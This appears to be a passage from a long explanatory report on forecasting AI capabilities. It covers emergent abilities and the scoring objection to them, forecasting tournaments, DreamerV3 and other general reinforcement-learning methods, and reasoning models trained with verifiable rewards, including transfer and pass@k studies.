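| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 100.0 | 67.2 | 0.4 |

The trivia scores rose steadily, and someone who had seen the first six could have guessed the last two fairly well. The first six addition scores suggested slow progress, but the score then jumped from 12 to 56 to 100 per cent. Scores for restoring reversed words stayed near zero at every size. The loss fell smoothly across all eight models, so it did not indicate which task would follow which pattern.

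The improvement looks abrupt partly because the largest model is 13 times the size of the next largest. Scores also depend on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 15 per cent of the additions with no example, 73 per cent with one and 56 per cent with fifty, so a single score can understate what a model can do.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic made this contrast their main subject in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* in 2022. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got it right 8 per cent of the time and the largest 80 per cent. They found similar jumps in other companies' models on programming and on a broad exam. They also stressed that developers can't list all of a model's abilities in advance, because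 people can type anything into it and some abilities are discovered only when someone tries them.

In the same year, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One case was the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 had done no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed partly because its design reads text in only one direction. PaLM, a Google model with the same kind of design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, so a forecaster who had taken GPT-3's failure as a limit of the method would have been wrong.

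### An objection about scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *k* tokens right with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. For an answer of ten tokens:

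| Accuracy for each token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 has learned a lot, but its test score hardly changes. When it improves by about the same amount from 0.8 to 0.99, its score rises from 11 to 90 per cent.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by counting wrong tokens, the jump in scores became a smooth improvement. With enough test questions, they also found that small models scored slightly above zero. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

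OpenAI researchers had seen signs of this in 2020. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* describes asking models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The loss on the correct answers fell smoothly as the models got larger. But the smallest models gave almost no probability to the right names, larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only the largest got both right.

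The objection explains much of the pattern and is a good reason to use finer measures. But the strict score is often the one that matters, because a program with one wrong token in ten usually won't run. A model can therefore become useful quite suddenly even when its per-token accuracy improves smoothly.

A smooth measure also helps a forecaster only if its trend can be extended accurately, because a small error in per-token accuracy becomes a larger error in the strict score. Someone who expects the next model to reach an accuracy of 0.97 per token predicts that it will get 74 per cent of ten-token answers right. If it reaches only 0.93, it will get 48 per cent right. In the presidents example, the forecaster would have needed to know the model size at which the right name becomes more likely than the wrong one. Forecasters cannot use any measure to predict an ability that nobody has thought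 to test.

### The 2021 forecasting tournament

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting tournament on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests by 30 June 2022 and in later years. Two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, were for language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and models had so far solved less than 10 per cent of them. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, from school to professional level.

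The forecasters' central prediction for MATH in June 2022 was about 13 per cent, and the actual result was 50.3 per cent. For MMLU they predicted about 57 per cent, and the result was 67.5 per cent. Steinhardt's second review, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, reports that both results were far into the upper tail of the forecasts, and that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. On the fourth test, which measured whether image classifiers resist deliberately misleading changes to a picture, progress was slower than the forecasters expected.

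The platform caused part of the overconfidence because it sometimes limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. In the comments on *AI Forecasting One Year In*, one participant thought that without the limit, the MMLU result might have fallen inside his range, but the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning and took the most common answer from many attempts. The MATH results that forecasters had seen in 2021 used neither technique. A forecast of compute alone could not have included these techniques, which added a great deal to what a model of a given size could do.

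A separate tournament in 2022 had a similar outcome. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI experts had assigned probabilities of 21 per cent to the actual result on MATH and 25 per cent to that on MMLU. Superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects, had assigned 9 and 7 per cent. These results show that informed people could be badly wrong about a particular test only a year ahead, at a time when the loss was predictable over several orders of magnitude. They don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI, since the 2016 survey had, if anything, erred in the other direction.

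### Predicting scores from loss

Researchers have since tried to close this gap by predicting the loss from compute, and then the test score from the loss. The second step usually uses an S-shaped curve that starts near chance and levels off near the maximum score. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which such curves predicted scores on MMLU and another broad collection of tests. It also notes that forecasts based on compute have a weakness, because two models trained with the same compute on different text can get different scores.

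In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed the published data. They transformed the scores so that a predictable trend would form a straight line, but only 39 per cent of cases fitted one closely. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Average loss may leave out information needed to predict test scores, since a model can get better at predicting numbers and worse at predicting names while its average stays the same. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore trains a small network to predict test scores from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were 44 per cent better than those of the usual S-shaped curves. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) instead adds prompt length to the scaling formula. Its fit held over three orders of magnitude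 in compute and four in prompt length.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* also notes that averages over many tasks follow smooth curves even though single tasks may improve, level off or get worse as models grow. An index that combines many tests is therefore easier to extrapolate than any one of them, but a forecaster can't use it to predict which tasks will improve next. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers now also train it with reinforcement learning, which can raise scores in ways that the original loss does not capture.

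## DreamerV3 and learning new tasks without retuning

DQN and AlphaZero kept almost the same settings across a family of similar games, but moving a method to a different kind of task usually took much more work. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) write in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that moving from video games to robotics takes substantial effort, expertise and computing power, because people have to find new hyperparameters.

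Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give an example. They list nine settings for two popular methods, Rainbow, a descendant of DQN for Atari games, and TD3, which controls simulated robots. Six of the nine differ, including these:

| Setting | Rainbow | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.001 |
| Examples in each training batch | 32 | 100 |
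| Steps between updates of the target network | 8,000 | 200 (effective) |
| Random steps at the start | 20,000 | 1,000 |

Finding these values by trial and error is practical for a small game but not for a task where one run takes weeks. A forecaster who saw reinforcement learning succeed at Atari, Go and simulated robots, one after another, could easily underestimate how much tuning it would need in the next field.

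### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3 is an attempt to do away with this search. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, first described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published a fuller version in 2025. It learns a world model, a set of networks that predict what the environment will do next, and the network that chooses actions practises only inside that model. Four processes run side by side:

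1. The agent plays in the real environment, and the program stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it got.
2. The world model learns from these records. It compresses each screen or set of sensor readings into a short code, then predicts the next code from the current one, the action and a memory of earlier steps. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue, and it reconstructs the original screen from the code.
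3. Starting from a stored situation, a network called the actor chooses an action, and the world model predicts the result. They repeat this for about 16 steps. A third network, the critic, estimates the total reward to come, including reward beyond those steps.
4. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated. The improved actor then plays in the real environment.

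MuZero also learns a model, but it searches through that model before each move, whereas Dreamer directly takes the action its actor chooses. Dreamer's model also learns from every screen, even when there is no reward. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters by stopping different training signals from shaping the codes. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing its inputs and much less on the signals from predicting rewards and values.

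### Keeping signals comparable

A reward might be 1 in one task and 1,000 in another. If a network starts by predicting zero, the second reward produces a squared error a million times as large as the first, so a learning rate that suits one task may ruin the other. DQN cut all rewards to 1 or −1, which hides the difference between a small reward and a large one. Dreamer uses a function called symlog:

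$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

Here sign(*x*) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and ln is the natural logarithm. Symlog turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.91, so the squared errors differ by a factor of about 100 instead of a million. Numbers near zero hardly change. The inverse function converts the network's output back to the original units.

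Dreamer applies symlog directly to numerical inputs, such as a robot's joint positions. For rewards, the network assigns a probability to each value in a fixed list, with the values close together near zero and further apart away from it. Training adjusts these probabilities, so the size of an adjustment does not depend on the size of the reward.

Two other techniques replace settings that people used to adjust. The actor explores because it gets a small bonus for varying its actions, but the right size for that bonus depends on how large the rewards are. Dreamer therefore divides the estimated total rewards by their typical range, but only if that range is greater than 1, because enlarging tiny totals would amplify noise. The second technique controls how much detail the world model keeps. Earlier world models needed different settings for 3D scenes, which are full of irrelevant detail,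 and for simple games, which a few pixels can decide. Dreamer simplifies its codes only until they reach a fixed threshold of predictability, and then training focuses on accuracy.

Hafner and colleagues switched off these and other devices one at a time on 14 tasks. The control on detail mattered most on average, but each device was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others.

### More than 150 tasks

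The *Nature* paper tests Dreamer on eight groups of tasks. The table shows how it compared with the best specialised methods in seven of them; the eighth is Minecraft.

| Group | Tasks | Dreamer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | Better than MuZero and other specialists |
| Atari, two hours of play | 26 | Behind EfficientZero, ahead of the rest |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | Better |
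| DMLab, tasks in 3D worlds | 30 | Better, with a tenth of the play |
| Simulated robots, sensor readings | 20 | About equal |
| Simulated robots, camera images | 20 | Better |
| BSuite, small diagnostic tests | 23 | Better |

The groups overlap, since the same 20 robot tasks appear twice with different inputs. Dreamer also beat PPO in every group. PPO is a standard method known for working on many tasks without much adjustment, and Hafner and colleagues chose one set of PPO settings to do well across all the groups, so this was a fair test of fixed settings. Both methods had the same amount of play, but Dreamer used more computation, because PPO can run about ten times faster.

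"One configuration" needs some qualification. The researchers varied how often Dreamer trained on each stored step, from 32 times in Atari to 1,024 in BSuite, though this depended more on the amount of play each test allowed than on the task. Earlier versions of Dreamer had also been built for robot control and Atari, so those groups of tasks weren't new to it. As with DQN, each task had its own trained network, so it was the learning method that worked across tasks, rather than any single network.

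Fixed settings can also suit some tasks poorly. Dreamer's discount rate of 0.997 gives it a horizon of about 333 steps, which is probably too short for Skiing, where the reward comes at the very end. In a 2024 revision of the preprint, Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer scored −29,965 in Skiing, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,337 for a human. PPO and MuZero, which used the same discount rate, did about as badly.

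### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a better test of whether Dreamer needs retuning, because each run took so long that extensive tuning would have been difficult. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, build a furnace and dig deep underground, in a world that is different every time. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. Earlier programs had collected diamonds, but only with the help of recordings of human play or a planned series of easier tasks.

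Dreamer ran with its default settings. In the 2023 preprint, 24 of 40 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and in the *Nature* version all ten agents did. Hafner and colleagues estimate that 100 million steps is about 100 days of play, but at Minecraft's 20 steps a second it is about 58 days. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor.

The *Nature* version also adds results for rival methods in Minecraft, the comparison with PPO across all groups, and the tests that switched techniques off. None of the rivals found a diamond, though two had been tuned for the game. In the 2024 revision, Dreamer scored an average of 9.1 out of a maximum of roughly 12, and the best rival averaged 7.1. All ten Dreamer agents found at least one diamond, but even at the end of training, Dreamer found one in only 0.4 per cent of episodes.

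Hafner and colleagues had also made the game easier to learn:

- Blocks broke within a few steps. Normally a player holds a button down for up to several hundred steps, and an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would have a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>560</sup> of doing so for 400 steps.
- Crafting a tool took a single action, with no need to move items around with a mouse.
- The agent received a list of its items as well as the picture on the screen.
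- It earned 1 point for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, starting with a log and including each pickaxe.

The list of rewards helped Dreamer a good deal because it set out the steps towards a diamond. Dreamer still had to work out how to get each item and how many of each it needed. For comparison, VPT, which learned from recordings of people and then from reinforcement learning, got diamonds in 2.5 per cent of episodes. It played without the faster block-breaking but used 720 graphics processors for nine days. Comparing the two results doesn't isolate how much human examples help, because the game, the data and the amount of computing all differed.

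### MR.Q, without practice inside a model

Dreamer learns to predict the world and practises in the resulting model, but Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that most of the benefit comes from the internal codes a network develops when it learns to predict. Their method, MR.Q, trains a network to predict the next situation, the reward and whether the episode will end. It then uses the network's internal codes to learn action values from real experience, much as DQN does. It never plans ahead in the model or practises on predicted experience.

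MR.Q is based on a mathematical result for a simplified case, in which values are weighted sums of the numbers in the code. In that case, learning values directly from experience gives the same answer as learning a model and calculating values from it. There is also a proven limit on the error in those values, which shrinks as predictions of rewards and next situations improve. The working version of MR.Q uses more flexible networks, so the equivalence no longer strictly applies, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

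Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 environments from four benchmarks with one set of hyperparameters. It was competitive with both specialised and general methods. It also used fewer network parameters than the general methods that learn world models, and trained much faster. Dreamer's dependence on reconstructing its inputs fits their explanation, but the test that showed this dependence left practice inside the model in place. Whether or not their explanation is right, a second and quite different design achieved similar breadth, which makes it less likely that Dreamer's breadth comes from a lucky combination of parts. However, the two methods share several techniques and were tested on much the same kinds of simulated tasks.

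### A learning rule found by machine

People designed both methods, but *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method whose central part a computer found. DiscoRL uses a second network, the meta-network, to produce the first network's targets, whereas DQN calculates them from rewards using a formula that a person wrote.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. Many agents learn from it at once, each in its own environment. The program then measures how well they perform and works back through their learning to calculate how each weight in the meta-network should change to improve their performance. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. Agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specified. Some of these predicted large rewards shortly before they arrived.

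The first rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games and also worked on ProcGen and DMLab, which were not used to discover it. Disco103 was discovered using all three groups. Both rules were then tested on other unseen environments, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that using more training environments, and more varied ones, produced better rules. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt, in which a rule learned on toy tasks gave only respectable results on Atari.

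Disco103 did less well in a small independent test. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used it to train small networks on six tasks for 4 million steps each. Disco103 did worse than DQN on four tasks and better on two. In Breakout it averaged 1.55 points, barely above the 1.42 of an untrained rule, while DQN scored 9.18. These agents were much smaller than the ones DiscoRL was designed for, trained for less time, and read the console's memory instead of the screen. The result is weak evidence about Disco103 at full scale, but it suggests that people may still have to match a discovered rule to suitable networks and settings.

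Computers can therefore take over part of the search for general methods. People still chose the environments, rewards and networks, and wrote the procedure that improved the rule. The search also required a lot of computation. Gaspard reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores. Using far less computation, he tried to replace human-designed games with 16 randomly generated ones. The resulting rule beat an untrained one on all 26 games he tested, but DQN beat it on all six human-designed games. If better rules need more varied environments, much of the human work may shift from designing algorithms to building those environments.

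Other researchers are trying different approaches. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to propose new learning rules and compares the results with PPO. It is hard to say which approach is best because researchers have rarely compared them directly, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

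### The bet on experience

David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero and DiscoRL, thinks this kind of learning can go much further. In April 2025, he and Richard Sutton wrote a paper on what they called the "Era of Experience". As The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* explains, they predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience, which would eventually far exceed the human data behind today's systems. Such agents would keep learning for months or years instead of stopping at release.

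Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company built around reinforcement learning. Sutton's Oak Lab is taking a similar approach. Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel, a shortcut that will run out, and self-taught systems to a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. On this view, language models are limited because they start from what people already know. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at DeepMind, expect language models to go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

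Developers already use reinforcement learning to improve language models, so the two sides disagree less about whether experience is useful than about where to start. AlphaZero is Silver's best example, but it had a perfect simulator and rules that decided who won. Dreamer needed weeks of play and rewards for intermediate steps to find a diamond in Minecraft, and a company can't cheaply repeat a medical trial or a business decision millions of times. Training on human text lets a system start on such work without that practice. But systems trained on text may not always stay ahead, especially where people can build good simulators.

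Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion from investors in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Kahn also reports that Junhyuk Oh, the first author of the DiscoRL paper, will lead its reinforcement learning. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing. Press coverage up to September 2026 includes no technical results, so the evidence for Ineffable's approach still comes mostly from its founders' earlier work at DeepMind.

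## Reasoning models and whether their training carries over

Since 2024, developers have let trained language models practise on problems, which combines the two approaches that Silver contrasts. People call the resulting models, such as OpenAI's o1, reasoning models because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This practice is easiest to set up where a program can check the answer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as such fields. Most paid work is outside these fields, so forecasters need to know whether a model that practises mathematics also gets better at other things.

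### Practice with an answer key

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 solutions to each question. A program rewards each solution that reaches the right final answer or, for code, passes a set of tests. It also gives a reward for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format, but nobody grades the reasoning itself. The program then works out how much better or worse each solution did than the rest of its group:

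$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for solution *i*, std is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the solution's advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

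If only one of the 16 solutions is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so it has to succeed sometimes before training can improve it. DQN similarly learned nothing useful in Montezuma's Revenge until it found a reward.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero could do so because it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The base model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with numerical answers. After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempted solutions, the figure was 77.9 per cent. It was 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records an earlier figure of 71.0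 instead of 77.9.)

The solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches. No one gave it examples of this during reinforcement learning, but its original training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models. People also helped late in training. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length at step 8,200, scores and solution lengths both jumped.

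### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six hard problems each year for the best school-age mathematicians, who must prove their answers. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems attempted the problems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. Together the two systems scored one point less than a gold medal required, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

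A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, reached gold-medal level, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Form of the problems | Translated by hand into formal language | Official text |
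| Form of the proofs | Formal | Ordinary prose |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the 4.5-hour limit |

OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. The software developer Simon Willison noted that both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. OpenAI tested its model internally, and three former medallists graded the answers. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for the Olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* problems.

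This looks like another case of Sutton's bitter lesson, with a general method overtaking a specialised one within a year, although the contrast is less sharp than the table suggests. AlphaProof already contained a general language model and a learning algorithm from board games. DeepMind had removed the formal language and the hand translation for Gemini, but it still provided extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a selected collection of good solutions, and hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. The two contests also had different problems, and language models had improved generally in the year between them.

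A formal proof in Lean still has the advantage that a computer can confirm it is correct, while Gemini's proofs needed expert graders. A prose proof has no single number to compare with an answer key, so the simple rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero are not enough to teach proof-writing. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the OpenAI team attributed its result to general reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. If that is right, developers can train models on tasks that a simple checking program can't score, though experts agree much more easily on whether a proof is valid than on whether an essay is good.

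Two months after the Olympiad, a version of Gemini reached gold level at a world programming contest. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that this result built directly on the Olympiad work. The result shows that the method works in a second field, but programming also has automatic checks, so it is little evidence about fields without such checks.

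### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

A cleaner way to measure transfer is to train a model on one field and test it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began with more than 20 publicly available reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved in other fields, but gains carried over more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained to imitate worked solutions.

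The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward for right answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
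|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, following instructions and similar | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the reinforcement-trained model's second average, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Imitation damaged the model's non-mathematical abilities, while reinforcement learning slightly improved them. This is probably because reinforcement learning adjusts the model's own answers instead of training it to copy another model's style. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and word probabilities much less than imitation did.

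The gain outside mathematics is hard to interpret. Two-thirds of the improvement in the second row comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. A base model may fail such a test partly because it doesn't give its answer in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that scored 13 per cent on a standard mathematics test largely because it ignored the answer template. An imitation stage taught it the template and brought the score to 55 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65. Only the last ten points look like transfer, and that transfer was from one kind of mathematics to another.

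*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the experiment with the same Qwen model and Huan's mathematics problems, and added a second model, Google's Gemma. Reinforcement learning improved both models' mathematics. On many other tests, identical training raised one model's score and lowered the other's. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not raise its scores on every test. Imitation sometimes worked better than reinforcement learning. On a hard science test, the Qwen model trained to imitate solutions scored higher than both Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning.

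Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics makes the system favour strategies that earn rewards there, and this preference spreads to problems the system treats as similar. If it learns to prefer an algebraic shortcut to working through every case, it will do better on a new puzzle that has such a shortcut and worse on one that requires checking the cases. In this model, whether the training helps or harms depends on what the new task requires and which strategies the system favoured at the start.

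Other experiments give equally mixed results. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a specialist model in each of four fields and calculated how well each was guaranteed to do in the other three. Nine of the twelve guarantees were better than the base model's. Training in mathematics helped every other field, by up to 25.9 points, but training in the other fields did little for mathematics or made it slightly worse. By contrast, *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) removed every mathematical example from the training data, and the model still improved on mathematics tests.

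*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) independently varied the questions a model practised on and the source of its reward. Practice on chat questions, with a second network (a reward model) scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as practice on mathematics with an answer key. The most important result for forecasting is that performance on open-ended tasks, such as ordinary chat, soon levelled off when the only reward came from an answer-checking program, whatever questions the model practised on. Further improvement required a reward model. The experiments used small models and single replies, so the results may not hold for large models on long tasks.

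### New abilities or more reliable ones

If training on chat improves mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics does, the ability may have been there already. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance is

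$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

One study compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, and made similar comparisons for programming and questions about images. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the share that a 32-billion-parameter model solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher before RLVR than after it.

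An example with two problems shows how this can happen. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a similar explanation, though the numbers here are illustrative.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A, but it has lost problem B, which it used to solve occasionally.

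Lucky guesses might explain some of the base models' success, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 hard school-level problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The researchers also found that the base model already assigned reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that current RLVR draws out abilities the base model already has, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new ones. DeepSeek gives a similar account, in which pretraining lets a model produce plausible candidate solutions and reinforcement learning then identifies and strengthens the good ones.

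Later work challenges the claim that training never adds anything. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made a fair number of them solvable, though as it continued, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. This suggests that training can add abilities, but 256 failures do not prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

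Cheng and colleagues compared the approaches Qwen used before and after training. They collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from each version and used a language model to sort them by approach. Training reduced the average number of approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used an approach absent from the base model's 16. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared pairs of positions directly, whereas 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the list. Again, the approach may have been rare in the base model rather than absent. If the base model uses an approach 2 per cent of the time, 72 per cent of 16-solution samples will not include it.

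In the same study, training lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts in most mathematics tests but raised it from 34 to 51 per cent on a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) cites other researchers who argue that longer training in varied fields extends what a model can solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides with a theorem, which states that the base model must overtake the trained model at large *k* if training reduces success on enough of the hardest problems, but need not otherwise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues, however, that ordinary RLVR mainly reweights what the base model contains unless it has outside help with exploration.

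Reweighting can matter a great deal in practice. A model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts is of little use without a checker to pick out the right attempt, and some fields have no checker. If training makes that proof the model's usual answer, users gain something they didn't have before, whether or not it counts as a new ability. The dispute matters more for long-range forecasts. If RLVR can only strengthen what the base model already does occasionally, its gains will run out unless base models also improve. Most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they cannot show where that limit lies for the largest systems.

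### FrontierMath and fields without an answer key

If transfer is weak, a forecaster should expect rapid progress in fields where answers can be checked automatically and slower progress elsewhere. If it is strong, gains in mathematics and code should soon be followed by gains in law, management and writing.

The first half of the weak-transfer prediction fits mathematics very well. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original problems with answers that a program can check, and its Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are research-level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so wrong answer keys may have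 lowered the earlier score. But even if the same share of Tier 4 had been unusable, a system able to solve the rest could have scored well over 50 per cent. Most of the rise must therefore be real, although better base models and more computation per answer presumably contributed to it along with reinforcement learning.

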